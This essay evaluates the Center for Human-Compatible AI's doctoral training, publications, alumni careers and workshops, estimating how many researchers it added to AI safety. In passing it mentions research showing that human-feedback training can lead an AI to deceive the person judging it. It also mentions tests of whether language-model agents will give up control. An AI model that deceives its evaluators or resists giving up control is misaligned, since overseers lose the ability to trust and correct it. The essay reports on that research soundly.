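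How much the delay matters depends on how soon one expects the most dangerous systems. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance of AI reaching a point after which new researchers can do little to make it safer. A student who needs five years has a 59 percent chance of finishing in time (0.9⁵), and one who needs six has a 53 percent chance. If the yearly chance is 20 percent, these figures fall to 33 and 26 percent. People who disagree about doctoral training may be disagreeing about the yearly chance.

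The best reply is that students do research while they train. Gleave's paper on adversarial policies came out in May 2019, before the end of his second year. According to Russell, Hadfield-Menell had 33 publications with 519 citations by September 2020, when he was still a student. Shah had seven, with 72 citations, but he had also sent out more than 100 issues of his newsletter.

The center also produced a substantial number of papers. Russell counted 32 by student researchers in the year to April 2023, more than one for each doctoral student. His report names about 18 with a CHAI doctoral student among the authors. Micah Carroll co-wrote seven of these, so output varied widely between students.

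If a student's papers are useful, the student is contributing during training, which partly answers the objection that a doctorate delays useful work. Doctoral training still doesn't help an organization that needs an experienced researcher now, and a first-year student's papers are unlikely to be as good as those of someone who has finished a doctorate.

Students also gave up less by starting a doctorate in 2016 than they did later, because there were very few safety jobs they could have taken instead. By January 2023, a student such as Lawrence Chan could get a job at a safety nonprofit before finishing the degree.

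CHAI also brought people in through internships and one-year fellowships, which take far less time than a doctorate. Beth Barnes was in the first group of interns in 2017, when she worked on algorithms that infer a person's goals, and later became a researcher at OpenAI. Alex Turner was an intern while he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He returned as a research fellow in 2022, left in 2023 and joined an alignment team at Google DeepMind. In Turner's case, CHAI could use this quicker route only because another university had already spent years training him.

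### Could a few professors train enough people?

CHAI's student intake shows no sign of having grown after 2021, although its renewed grant was worth more than twice as much each year. Between 16 and 18 of the listed students started in the five years from 2017 to 2021, or a little over three a year. CHAI lists ten who started in the next four years (four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025), an average of 2.5 a year. The page has missed students before, so the true number may be higher.

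The shortage of advisers is a likely reason. Russell advises at least five of those ten students, and CHAI does not name an adviser for four of the others. He was also the center's main public voice. In the year to April 2023, according to his own report, he gave "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" and met officials or legislators from several countries. This may well have been worth doing, but it left him less time for students.

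The center has since added two investigators at Berkeley, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. Pierson studies inequality and healthcare, and Chang uses AI to study human behavior and improve public health. Both can take doctoral students, but many of those students will probably work on subjects only loosely related to the center's original problem, the control of advanced AI.

People usually defend small doctoral programs by pointing out that some graduates become professors and train their own students. Erdem Bıyık is the clearest example from CHAI. He finished his bachelor's degree in Turkey in 2017, the year Dorsa Sadigh completed her doctorate at Berkeley. She became his adviser at Stanford, where he earned a PhD in 2022. He then spent a year as a postdoc at Berkeley with Russell and Dragan before becoming an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, where he can train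 a third generation.

Bıyık's research also stayed close to CHAI's. With Sadigh and others, he studied how a robot can learn what someone wants from both demonstrations of a task and the person's choices between possible ways of doing it. They found that combining the two could work better than using either alone. Russell considered this a step toward machines that can learn people's preferences from many sources, including documents and objects as well as direct observation. CHAI deserves only modest credit, though, because Sadigh had spent little of her own doctorate there.

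Julian Yocum moved in the other direction. He studied physics and AI at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him, and started a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. His case shows that a former student can send good applicants back to the center, but this doesn't make the center larger, because Yocum took one of its few places.

These are two cases, and CHAI does not publish a count of its alumni's students, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Four of the 29 doctoral students (Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Andrea Bajcsy) and two former postdocs (Bıyık and Karthika Mohan) became professors. If each of the six takes one new doctoral student a year, together they will take on more than twice as many as CHAI has recently. If only half of those students work on safety, that is still slightly more than CHAI's own intake.

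Growth through professors helps answer the objection about scale, but it makes the problem of slowness worse. Hadfield-Menell started at MIT in July 2021. A student who joined him that autumn and took five or six years would finish in 2026 or 2027, more than a decade after CHAI opened. Each step of this growth takes about as long as the center's first grant lasted.

Students who started organizations expanded the field faster. Gleave's nonprofit grew quickly, though it mostly hired people trained elsewhere. CHAI's students also helped outside researchers before graduating. Russell reported that Hadfield-Menell remotely advised graduate students at other universities who wanted to take up AI safety. Hadfield-Menell also organized workshops on reliable or aligned AI at three major machine learning conferences between 2016 and 2018. The people he advised were not CHAI students, so a count of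 the center's graduates understates its reach.

### Did the training fit the problem?

Some doubts about relevance concern CHAI's central theory, the theory of assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, who did more than any other student to develop it, doesn't think building current systems around it would do much to prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, the theory was mainly useful to students as practice in reasoning carefully about how machines should act under uncertainty about what people want.

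Russell has continued to aim for systems that people can prove to be safe. In his 2023 report, he argued that language models made this more important, because nobody knows the principles by which a trained neural network works. That is a good reason to want a different kind of AI, but it is less helpful to a company that needs to find out whether a language model it has already built is dangerous. Students who learned to test and attack trained systems were better prepared for the AI that companies built than students who learned to write proofs, which was mainly preparation for Russell's alternative.

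Judging by their titles, only one of the roughly 18 student papers that Russell names from that year is plainly about language models. It compares how well language models and people predict the next piece of a text. Its first author was Chan, who by then was working at safety nonprofits. Most of the other papers were about coordination, recommender systems or learning from rewards.

The mismatch was smaller than it looks from the titles. Companies train language models partly by having people rate the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and CHAI's students had long studied how machines learn from imperfect feedback. Rachel Freedman, for example, worked on what a system should do when its teachers have different kinds of expertise. Scott Emmons later helped show how training on human feedback can lead to deception when the AI can see more than the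 person judging it.

The center's projects also changed. CHAI describes one intern who worked with Emmons on a benchmark for methods of explaining language models' behavior, and another who has been testing whether agents built on such models will give up control to avoid a failure. The second project resembles the off-switch problem, but it uses real systems instead of an idealized robot. So students who had started with the theory, or the people they mentored, could move to newer systems when these became important, though the move took several years.

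Another worry is that universities reward the wrong research. Doctoral students need publications that a wide range of reviewers will accept, and those reviewers may have little interest in risks from machines that do not yet exist. CHAI chose to submit papers to the most selective general conferences, which gave its students a strong incentive to pick problems that other AI researchers already cared about.

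It is hard to judge how well doctoral training worked, partly because people disagree about which papers count as safety research. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled as a side project in 2020, covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change society profoundly. They aimed to include nearly all the formal papers produced since 2016 by organizations with an explicit interest in safety, about 360 in total. CHAI was one of the four largest contributors of technical research, along with DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

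This is a favorable result for a university group competing with two well-funded companies. But Riedel and Deibel warned that counts of papers and citations are very poor measures of importance. The totals can also be unstable. Technical papers from the safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and CHAI's output fell too. The pandemic may have caused the drop, or the compilers may not yet have found all the recent papers.

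Jacob Steinhardt, one of Dan Hendrycks's advisers, objected that the database favored established organizations over junior doctoral students. It included a 2019 paper by Hendrycks with DeepMind co-authors but left out another from the same year, on how well image recognition copes with distorted pictures, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. Steinhardt acknowledged his bias, but the comparison was a fair test of the database's rules.

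Riedel added the missing paper to the database but doubted that it belonged there, because he thought it would have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt thought similar work would probably have come out within three years, and considered it unreasonable to demand more than that. He also said that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail Riedel's test.

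This is a significant concession from Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate who admired these papers. It suggests that much of the students' research sped up work that others would have done later. A gain of up to three years could still be valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but it would matter very little if the result was not important for safety.

Academic standards sometimes improved safety research, as in Andrew Critch's work on cooperation between programs. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if each does so only when it can prove that the other will. This condition seems circular, but it can be met because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the programs can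 find such a proof.

Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that this would also work for programs with limited computing power, but the conjecture was hard to formalize well enough for peer review. According to Russell, Critch started on the problem at MIRI and published the result in a logic journal in 2019, while at CHAI. In this case, meeting the standards of academic publishing led him to turn a plausible idea into a theorem that others could check.

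The center also questioned its own priorities. In 2020 Critch and David Krueger wrote a long report on how 29 areas of AI research relate to existential risk. They argued that an AI system could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, and that researchers had neglected the dangers from many AI systems interacting with one another. The original assistance game leaves out those dangers because it has only one person and one machine. Russell said these dangers would become a significant part of CHAI's agenda.

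Outside opinion of the center was generally good. According to EA Forum, it was one of four organizations that Founders Pledge recommended in a report on protecting the long-term future. That judgment was not fully independent, and it covered the whole center, including Russell's influence on policy and public opinion, so it is little evidence of whether doctoral training was the best part of the center's work.

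### Would they have worked on safety anyway?

Open Philanthropy hoped the center would lead to more people working on AI safety "than otherwise would have". By that standard, CHAI should get credit only for people who would not have worked on safety without it. Among the 29, nine former students clearly work on safety, so CHAI could claim nine at most, and the real number is lower.

At least three of the nine, Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Filan and Shah, had turned to AI safety before they joined CHAI. Shah, for example, came to act on a belief he already held.

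The center may still have made a difference to him. Without a safety group at Berkeley, he might have finished his doctorate in programming languages and entered the field later, or left for a company. His case is good evidence that CHAI made it easier to change direction, but it does little to show that CHAI gave him the motive.

CHAI seems to have influenced Sam Toyer more deeply. As an undergraduate in Australia, he worked on estimating people's poses from video, handling satellite data and using neural networks to speed up planning. None of this was about safety. At CHAI he became interested in machines that can infer and follow their owners' preferences, and he is now on OpenAI's model safety team. He may already have had that interest when he applied, since he chose to work with Russell.

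The evidence about the other five is too limited to settle the question. If each of the nine had an 80 percent chance of working on safety without CHAI, the center added about two people to the field (9 × 0.2 = 1.8). If the chance was 50 percent, it added between four and five. Both numbers look small relative to the center's budget, but they exclude the research, the interns and any improvement in the quality of the nine people's work. They also exclude students who work partly on safety and those who have yet to finish.

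A comparison with other new AI PhDs could narrow the range. The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey records what kinds of employers hire new computing PhDs in North America, and Stanford's AI Index has used its data to track AI graduates' moves from universities into industry. But both classify graduates by type of employer rather than by what they work on, so a graduate who tests the safety of OpenAI's models and one who improves advertisements at Google would both count as working in industry.

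The surveys can therefore show only whether CHAI's students were unusually likely to take university posts, and CHAI had too few graduates for even that comparison to mean much. Four of its first seven graduates (57 percent) took university posts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 90 percent. Almost any plausible national figure would fall within that range.

Nine of 29 CHAI students (31 percent) work on safety, almost certainly a higher share than among AI graduates in general, because safety was a very small part of AI for most of this period. But some students chose CHAI because they already cared about safety, so the difference reflects both the training and who signed up for it. A fairer comparison would be with students who had similar records and interests and entered the larger Berkeley AI lab in the same years, but joined other groups.

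The center's accounts of its alumni can't fill this gap, because it chose whom to feature. In 2020 Russell profiled four former or departing students whom CHAI considered likely to make substantial contributions to alignment and safety. Three of the four were professors or about to become professors, compared with three of all seven students who had finished by the end of 2021. The profiles alone would therefore overstate the share of CHAI's graduates who became professors.

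### Did the workshops change what people worked on?

CHAI also tried to influence researchers it did not train. Its annual workshop brought together professors, students and others who wanted to reduce existential risks from AI, along with some newcomers. Russell reported that attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020.

The growth in workshop attendance up to 2019 is more impressive than the later growth, because people had to travel to Berkeley. The 2020 workshop was online, which made it much easier to attend. CHAI drew up the guest list from past participants' recommendations, so attendance depended on how many people it wanted to invite as well as how many wanted to come.

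The workshops brought former students back into contact with the center. Sadigh was a main speaker in 2020. Flint described that year's workshop, where several graduates with research posts at other universities gave talks, in *Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*. He left with his clearest picture yet of CHAI's technical research and summarized it for other alignment researchers. A monastic community in the Berkeley hills was supporting his work, so the workshop's audience extended beyond university departments.

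In October 2022 CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the US National Science Foundation. It brought together a broader group of 51 participants, including specialists in safety engineering, programming languages, philosophy, law, health care and defense, to write a research agenda for AI systems whose safety people can verify. Russell does not say in his 2023 report how many of them went on to work on that agenda.

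In a survey about the 2020 workshop, a little over half of the participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of it. This is the most direct evidence that CHAI changed what people did, and it would be a remarkable result for a meeting of a few days. Russell did not give the response rate. If all 150 attendees answered, at least 76 reported a change. If only half answered, the number could be as low as 38, a quarter of those who attended.

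The answers are also hard to interpret. Most participants were already strongly interested in the subject, so a "significant change" may often have meant moving from one safety problem to another. People who have just enjoyed a workshop tend to rate it generously when its organizers ask how useful it was. Researchers also change projects often, and in 2020 the pandemic forced many to. The report came out that September, too early to know whether the changes would last.

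CHAI could have learned more about the workshop's effect by choosing at random among equally suitable candidates when it had more of them than places. Two years later, it could have measured that effect without relying on anyone's opinion, by comparing the publications and jobs of the people it invited with those of the people it turned away.
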